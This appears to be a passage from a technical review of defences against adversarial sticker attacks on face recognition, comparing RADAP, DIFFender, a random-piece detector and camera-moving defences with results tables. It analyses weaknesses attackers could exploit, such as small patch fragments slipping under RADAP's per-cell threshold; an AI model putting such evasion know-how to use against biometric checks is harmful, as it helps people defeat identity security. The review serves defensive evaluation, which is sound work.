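Adversarial training stopped only a minority of evasion attempts by people who were not in the network's training data. A face system can instead search for stickers before it computes an embedding, then either cover them or reject the photograph.

The fullest test of this approach is RADAP. Liu and colleagues, who published it in *Pattern Recognition* in 2025, compared it with older defences on both closed-set identification and verification, and also varied the number of patches. (SAC, one of the older defences, comes from a different team whose first author is also called Liu.)

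### Training on irregular patches

RADAP uses a segmenter, a network that marks suspicious pixels, and covers whatever the segmenter marks. Its developers wanted it to work against patches of any shape, so they generate irregular masks at random. The program fills a grid with random complex numbers Z, divides each by its spatial frequency raised to a power δ, and converts the result into a grey image:

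G = Norm( Re( IDFT( Z / freq^δ ) ) )

IDFT, the inverse Fourier transform, turns frequencies back into pixels. Re keeps the real part, and Norm rescales the values. The division weakens fine detail, so G looks like soft clouds. The program then keeps the brightest fraction λ of the pixels as the mask, which consists of one or more separate blobs with curved outlines.

The developers train the face network on photographs partly covered by these masks, with λ anywhere from 0 to 1, so that it learns to recognise people from incomplete faces. They also use masks covering 2% to 30% of the image to make attacks for training the segmenter. The program optimises the pixels inside the mask for evasion and stops after a random number of steps between 1 and 1,000, so the segmenter learns from both faint, half-finished patterns and fully optimised ones.

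The training loss gives extra weight to the edges of a patch. As Liu and colleagues define it, with M for the true mask, M̂ for the segmenter's estimate and g for the strength of the true mask's edge at each pixel, the loss is

−(1/HW) Σ e^(βg) [ M log M̂ + (1 − M) log(1 − M̂) ]

where H and W are the image's height and width, and β is 1. Far from an edge, g is 0 and the weight is 1. With the published filter values, g is 4 beside a straight edge, so a mistake there counts e⁴, or about 55, times as much. This should help most against several small patches, which have more border for a segmenter to miss.

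### Filling whole cells

The segmenter is a neural network, so an attacker who has its parameters can design a patch that it fails to mark. Liu and colleagues therefore add a step called split-and-fill, which divides the 112 by 112 pixel image into 64 cells of 14 by 14 pixels. It covers a whole cell if the segmenter has marked more than 14 of the cell's 196 pixels, and otherwise leaves the whole cell uncovered.

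The rule covers a whole cell once 15 of its pixels are marked, so for a patch to stay visible, the attacker now has to keep almost all of its pixels in every cell from being marked. The rule works on each cell separately, so the number of patches doesn't matter.

Even with a perfect segmenter, the program ignores any piece of a patch that occupies 14 pixels or fewer in a cell, which leaves a small gap. An attacker could in theory use 14 pixels in each of the 64 cells, or 7.1% of the image. A square piece that small is less than four pixels wide, or about half a centimetre if the photograph spans 15 centimetres of the scene. The attacker would therefore need dozens of tiny stickers that a camera could still resolve.

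### Identifying 100 people

Liu and colleagues tested closed-set identification on photographs of 100 people using MobileFaceNet, a compact face network. The attacker had full access to this network but did not account for the defence. The table gives the share of people correctly identified under evasion attacks.

| Defence | No attack | Random rectangles | Irregular masks | Glasses | Sticker mask | Respirator |
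|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOA | 80.07% | 30.77% | 12.47% | 3.15% | 24.58% | 1.20% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 87.59% | 54.90% | 22.40% | 47.26% | 60.75% | 13.35% |
| PatchCleanser | 92.70% | 49.30% | 12.10% | 5.18% | 63.21% | 0.44% |
| SAC | 92.97% | 88.98% | 21.83% | 30.76% | 90.66% | 79.24% |
| RADAP without split-and-fill | 94.00% | 92.11% | 78.86% | 91.39% | 92.55% | 87.46% |
| RADAP with split-and-fill | 94.01% | 89.97% | 69.79% | 84.72% | 91.28% | 83.55% |

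Only some of these columns are relevant to multi-sticker attacks. The random rectangles and irregular masks can consist of several separate parts, while glasses frames and a respirator normally form one connected region each. Liu and colleagues don't say how many pieces the sticker mask has, so its results are weak evidence either way.

On random rectangles, RADAP leads SAC by only about three percentage points, and part of that lead comes from the face network. SAC's figures in the table match those for a network trained with ordinary rectangular masks. On the network that RADAP uses, SAC reaches 90.17%, which cuts the lead to two points. On irregular masks, the same change raises SAC only to 24.09%, so little of RADAP's large advantage there comes from the face network. SAC extends the areas it marks to squares, which fit rectangles much better than curved blobs.

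Liu and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of rectangles and describe RADAP's performance as consistently robust. They include a version of SAC that is given the true number of patches in advance, which a real defender wouldn't know. They argue that needing to know this number weakens both SAC and PatchCleanser against several patches. However, they don't state whether the rectangles shrank as their number grew, so the effect of number may again be mixed with the effect of total area.

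Three other face networks showed the same pattern, although the segmenter had been trained only on attacks against MobileFaceNet. Against random rectangles, RADAP without split-and-fill identified 91% to 94% of people, and SAC identified 89% to 92%. Against irregular masks, the figures were 81% to 84% for RADAP and 21% to 25% for SAC.

The results for impersonation were nearly identical to those for evasion, at 92.23% and 78.79% for RADAP. But Liu and colleagues again counted how often the system named the right person. An impersonation also failed if the system named a third person, so these figures don't give the share of attackers who passed as their target.

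### What limits the accuracy

Liu and colleagues repeated the test, this time giving the defender the patches' exact positions. Accuracy was 92.12% for random rectangles and 78.90% for irregular masks, almost the same as with RADAP's segmenter. A better segmenter would therefore hardly help against these attacks, because the remaining errors came from covering the face.

Training the face network on covered faces made a much larger difference. With the positions known, a network without this training identified 55.32% of people behind irregular masks. Training with rectangular masks raised this to 71.93%, and training with irregular ones raised it to 78.90%. This training also explains why RADAP does better on clean photographs than an ordinary undefended network (94.00% against 89.43%), since the retrained network scores 94.09% without any patch removal.

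For the segmenter, irregular training patches and edge weighting largely replace each other. The table shows accuracy on three of the attacks.

| Training of the segmenter | Glasses | Random rectangles | Irregular masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular patches, ordinary loss | 78.55% | 92.11% | 65.87% |
| Rectangular patches, edge-weighted loss | 90.64% | 92.12% | 77.57% |
| Irregular patches, ordinary loss | 91.20% | 92.05% | 78.76% |
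| Irregular patches, edge-weighted loss | 91.39% | 92.11% | 78.86% |

Neither change makes a difference against rectangular stickers. A defender who expects ordinary rectangular stickers would gain more from a face network that still recognises partly covered faces than from a more elaborate segmenter.

### When the attacker knows about RADAP

In the adaptive test, the attacker also had the segmenter's parameters. Liu and colleagues replaced the segmenter's yes-or-no decisions with a smooth curve to optimise the attack, as Xu and colleagues had done for PatchZero. The test covered evasion in the 100-person task.

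| Defence | Random rectangles | Irregular masks | Glasses | Sticker mask | Respirator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing | 28.47% | 9.53% | 18.09% | 25.11% | 0.00% |
| PatchCleanser | 49.30% | 12.10% | 5.18% | 63.21% | 0.44% |
| SAC | 85.37% | 26.29% | 14.42% | 88.88% | 69.83% |
| RADAP without split-and-fill | 61.38% | 26.40% | 16.45% | 71.90% | 4.61% |
| RADAP with split-and-fill | 89.76% | 69.75% | 82.85% | 91.15% | 81.81% |

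When the attacker takes the defence into account, RADAP without split-and-fill loses about 31 percentage points of accuracy on random rectangles and 52 on irregular masks. With split-and-fill, accuracy barely changes. On irregular masks, the step lowers accuracy by nine points when the attacker ignores the defence, but raises it by 43 when the attacker takes the defence into account.

A drop from 69.79% to 69.75% is so small that the attack itself needs a closer look. Split-and-fill makes a second yes-or-no decision when it compares the number of marked pixels in a cell with 14. Liu and colleagues describe a smooth replacement for the segmenter's decision but none for this one. An attack that directly pushed the number of marked pixels in each cell below the limit would be a harder test. On irregular masks, the adaptive attack was also weaker than the ordinary one, leaving SAC with 26.29%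 accuracy compared with 21.83%. A real attacker would use whichever worked better.

The patches also differ from printed stickers because the attacker could change each colour value inside the mask by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A skin pixel with a value of 0.7 could drop to 0.4 but not to black, so the face remained partly visible through the patch. This makes the attack weaker than a solid sticker, but possibly harder to find. The segmenter was trained on patches with the same limit, so these results don't show how well it would mark a plain black sticker.

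### The same segmenter in verification

Liu and colleagues then applied the segmenter, without retraining it, to face networks that compare pairs of people from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). The table gives the true accept rate (TAR) at a false accept rate (FAR) of 0.001 for a MobileFaceNet trained with the ArcFace method.

| Defence | No attack | Glasses | Random rectangles | Irregular masks |
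|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 91.80% | 8.36% | 36.63% | 22.43% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 88.80% | 32.83% | 83.86% | 79.50% |
| SAC | 98.16% | 0.00% | 82.63% | 0.00% |
| RADAP without split-and-fill | 98.20% | 83.93% | 92.40% | 90.16% |
| RADAP with split-and-fill | 98.03% | 73.10% | 89.23% | 86.96% |

This is the most direct evidence that a removal defence which doesn't count patches can work in face verification. A segmenter trained on attacks against a 100-person classifier also marked patches well enough to protect comparisons between people who weren't in its training data. That makes sense, because it has to recognise the patch, not the person.

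The best figures, however, come from the version without split-and-fill, which did badly against an adaptive attacker in the 100-person task. Liu and colleagues ran no adaptive attack on verification, so the 86.96% for the complete defence was also measured against an attacker who did not take the defence into account.

RADAP scored 11 points higher against irregular masks in verification (90.16%) than in closed-set identification (78.86%), but this doesn't show that it protects verification better, because the tests differed in several ways. In closed-set identification, a badly damaged embedding still counts as correct if the other 99 people match it even less well, whereas in verification the similarity has to exceed a threshold that the experimenter can adjust. The two tests also used different photographs and differently trained networks. The attack on the classifier lowered the score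 for the correct name, while the attack on verification changed the similarity between two embeddings.

Even the ranking of the defences differs between the two tasks. On random rectangles, SAC beat local gradient smoothing by 34 points in the 100-person task but came slightly behind it in verification. On irregular masks, SAC still identified about a fifth of the 100 people, but its TAR in verification was zero. Someone choosing a defence for verification from the closed-set results would have rejected local gradient smoothing too early.

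### How much the verification figures can bear

The table has no row for an undefended network, so it doesn't show how much damage the attack did. This matters most for the largest of the five verification networks, a transformer. With that network, JPEG compression alone kept the TAR at 90.86% for random rectangles and 91.96% for irregular masks. RADAP scored 97.60% and 97.96%, and local gradient smoothing was within one percentage point of that on both. The attack may have been weak against this network.

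The threshold also seems to depend on only the three or four most similar impostor pairs. Every TAR in the table is a multiple of 1/3,000, within rounding, which suggests 3,000 genuine pairs. LFW's standard test list has the same number of impostor pairs, so a FAR of 0.001 would mean accepting three of them.

Liu and colleagues do not state the attacker's aim in this test. A falling TAR suggests evasion, but impersonation could also cause it. If the attacks made strangers look more similar and the experimenters then reset the threshold to keep the FAR at 0.001, the threshold would rise and more genuine pairs would fail. The published formulas don't settle the question, because for evasion in verification they maximise the cosine similarity to the attacker's own photograph, which would make a match more likely. They make sense only if "similarity" there means distance.

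The verification comparison does not include PatchCleanser or DOA. PatchCleanser's double masking could work on accept-or-reject decisions, as explained earlier, and Arvinte and colleagues had already adapted DOA to face pairs. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether finding the patches works better in verification than covering every position or training the network to resist them.

### DIFFender on faces

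DIFFender locates patches with a diffusion model and repaints them. Kang and colleagues tested it on LFW photographs with FaceNet. They had tuned it on a few attacked photographs of everyday objects and did not retune it for faces. The attacks were GDPA and RHDE, which uses realistic stickers.

| Defence | No attack | GDPA | RHDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 56.3% | 42.8% |
| JPEG compression | 44.1% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
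| Digital watermarking | 37.1% | 15.2% | 7.2% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 60.9% | 71.9% | 53.5% |
| SAC | 100.0% | 77.3% | 43.2% |
| Jedi | 100.0% | 74.2% | 43.9% |
| DIFFender | 100.0% | 81.1% | 60.7% |

DIFFender improved accuracy by 25 points against GDPA and by 18 against RHDE. Against the realistic stickers, SAC and Jedi were hardly better than no defence, although Jedi had helped somewhat in the ImageNet test.

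JPEG compression alone did almost as much harm as the realistic stickers. It reduced accuracy on clean faces from 100% to 44.1%, while the undefended network recognised 42.8% of the faces with realistic stickers and 56.3% of those under GDPA. Kang and colleagues explain that face recognition depends on fine local features, which processing the whole image can destroy. That can't be the full explanation, because the TAR on clean faces was 91.80% after JPEG compression in Liu and colleagues' verification test. The compression strength or the network's sensitivity to it probably differed between the two tests.

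The figures for local gradient smoothing are also odd, since accuracy is higher under GDPA than on clean photographs, and an attack should not make faces easier to recognise. Kang and colleagues don't explain the anomaly, and it is a reason to be cautious about differences of a few points elsewhere in the table.

The results are best read as evidence about identification, because the test was probably not verification. Kang and colleagues write about a "classifier" and report accuracy, without mentioning pairs, a threshold or a FAR. The perfect clean score also fits their usual procedure of testing only on images that the undefended network classifies correctly.

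The network recognised more people from DIFFender's repainted faces than it did without a defence. This result doesn't show whether repainting can also make a face match a stranger's. To find out whether wrong acceptances increased, an experimenter would also have to repaint impostor pairs, which are pairs of photos showing two different people.

### Refusing the photograph

A face system can also detect an attack without repairing it. Xie, Luo and Lu (2023), in *A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems*, describe a detector that works as follows:

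1. The program picks two random points in the photograph and draws a horizontal and a vertical line through each, which cuts the image into nine pieces of different sizes.
2. It enlarges each piece to 224 by 224 pixels.
3. A network estimates how likely it is that each piece contains part of an attack.
4. If the estimate exceeds a threshold for even one piece, the system refuses the photograph.

The idea is that an attacker has to fool this detector nine times, rather than once as with a whole-image detector, without knowing where the image will be cut. The detector doesn't need the identity of the person in the picture, so it can protect identification and verification equally.

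Xie and colleagues trained it on photographs of 1,834 people and tested it on 526 others. The attacks were a pattern on the forehead, as on a hat, and a pattern on glasses. Their adaptive attack minimises a loss with three terms:

L = L_sim + αL_cls + βL_tv

The first term changes the similarity between faces, the second rewards patterns the detector classifies as normal, and the third keeps the pattern smooth enough to print. The table gives the share of attacks the detector missed. The ranges cover both types of attack and, in the first two columns, several detector networks.

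| Detector | Attacker ignores it | Attacker knows the method | Attacker also has its parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0–0.2% | 3.3–46.6% | 99.1–100% |
| Nine equal pieces | 0% | 0–0.1% | 68.6–95.3% |
| Nine random pieces | 0% | 0–3.8% | 36.5–59.1% |

Examining the whole image works as well as cutting it up when the attacker ignores the detector. Cutting it up helps when the attacker knows the method, and random cuts help most when the attacker also has the parameters. Even then, more than half of the forehead patterns went undetected.

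The true figure for a determined attacker is probably higher, because Xie and colleagues used α = 0.001 in the last column. In a separate test where the attacker knew only the method, raising α to 0.1 increased the share of missed attacks on random pieces from 0% to 3.1% for the forehead and from 0.6% to 9.1% for glasses. They don't report the same test for an attacker who also knows the parameters. Trying to evade the detector weakened the attack only slightly. For impersonation with a forehead pattern, it lowered the average similarity to the victim from 0.457 to 0.447.

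Several stickers could be easier to detect than one, because the attacker would have to hide all of them, but each would also be smaller. During training, a piece counts fully as attacked only if more than 800 of its pixels, measured before enlargement, belong to the pattern. One of FaceAdv's stickers would cover about 1,150 pixels at this resolution. If it were cut in half, each piece would contain about 575 of them, too few to count fully. Xie and colleagues trained one version on patterns made of several random shapes, and it caught every forehead and glasses attack, but they did not test it on a face with separate stickers.

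False alarms were rare on ordinary photographs. In the main tests, the versions with random pieces refused 0% to 1.3% of them. The rate rose to 3.75% for a version trained on a different set of faces, and to 4.37% on one set of faces when the training patterns had random shapes. The experiments did not separately test people with plasters, patterned headbands or similar harmless items, which are likely to cause more false alarms than bare faces.

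Refusing a photograph is a good response to impersonation, since the attacker doesn't get in. It does less against evasion, because someone who wants to avoid a match succeeds if the system discards the picture and nobody follows up on the alarm.

### Moving the camera

A defence can also collect more evidence by looking from another angle. *Embodied Active Defense* does this with two networks. One combines each new image with a running summary of the earlier ones and updates the answer. The other uses this summary to choose the next camera movement. A patch that blends in from the front may visibly fail to match the shape of the face from the side.

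The method aims for the movement that reduces uncertainty most. With y for the correct answer, b for the summary and o for the new image, it looks for the largest value of

H(y | b) − H(y | b, o)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the system gives "same person" and "different person" equal probability, which is an entropy of 1 bit. If a view from the left would change this to 90% and 10%, the entropy would fall to 0.47 bits. If a view from above would change it only to 60% and 40%, the entropy would still be 0.97 bits. The system should therefore move left.

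*Embodied Active Defense* proves that, with unlimited data and network capacity, a common training objective leads to this behaviour. The proof concerns how much information the system collects and does not guarantee a correct answer under attack. A successful patch can make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence, so low entropy alone offers no protection. The system has to learn from correctly labelled attacked scenes that some confident predictions are wrong, so its developers train it on a broad set of stand-in patches rather than the output of one particular attack.

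The paper reports that the method reduced the average success rate of attacks unseen in training by 95%. This is a relative reduction, so attacks that originally succeeded 80% of the time would still succeed 4% of the time. The paper defines the attack mathematically as one rectangular patch, and the face tests used a single patch attached to glasses. Nothing in the method depends on the number of patches, but its performance against separate stickers on the forehead and cheeks is unknown.

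*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, a 2025 paper from the same group, presents a successor and lists several weaknesses of the earlier method. The earlier method chooses the best next step without planning ahead, which can make the camera return to views it has already taken. Its training also requires a differentiable simulation, which is slow, can be numerically unstable and doesn't match real physical movement well. The successor instead learns by trial and error, with a reward after each step, and plans several steps ahead.

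Both versions need a camera that can move around the person, or a person who turns their head on request. This could be done with a door scanner or a phone, but not in a system that checks an uploaded passport photograph.

### Tests with printed stickers

Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of physical test. In a laboratory test, researchers photograph people wearing the printed pattern, with light and distance controlled, and feed the pictures to a face network or a commercial service. In a real-world test, the wearer stands in front of a complete product, such as a phone's face unlock or a payment application, with uncontrolled light and background.

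In the face tests of RADAP, DIFFender and the random-piece detector, the researchers added the patterns to existing photographs by computer. Kang and colleagues also filmed printed stickers, but on everyday objects rather than faces.

Printing could change the results in either direction. It weakens some attacks considerably, as it did FaceAdv's impersonation attempts, so some attacks that succeed in digital tests may fail in print even without a defence. But printing and photographing a pattern also change its colours and soften its edges, so a segmenter trained on sharp digital patches may mark less of it. RADAP's edge-weighted training could be particularly sensitive to this because it teaches the segmenter to follow pixel-exact boundaries.
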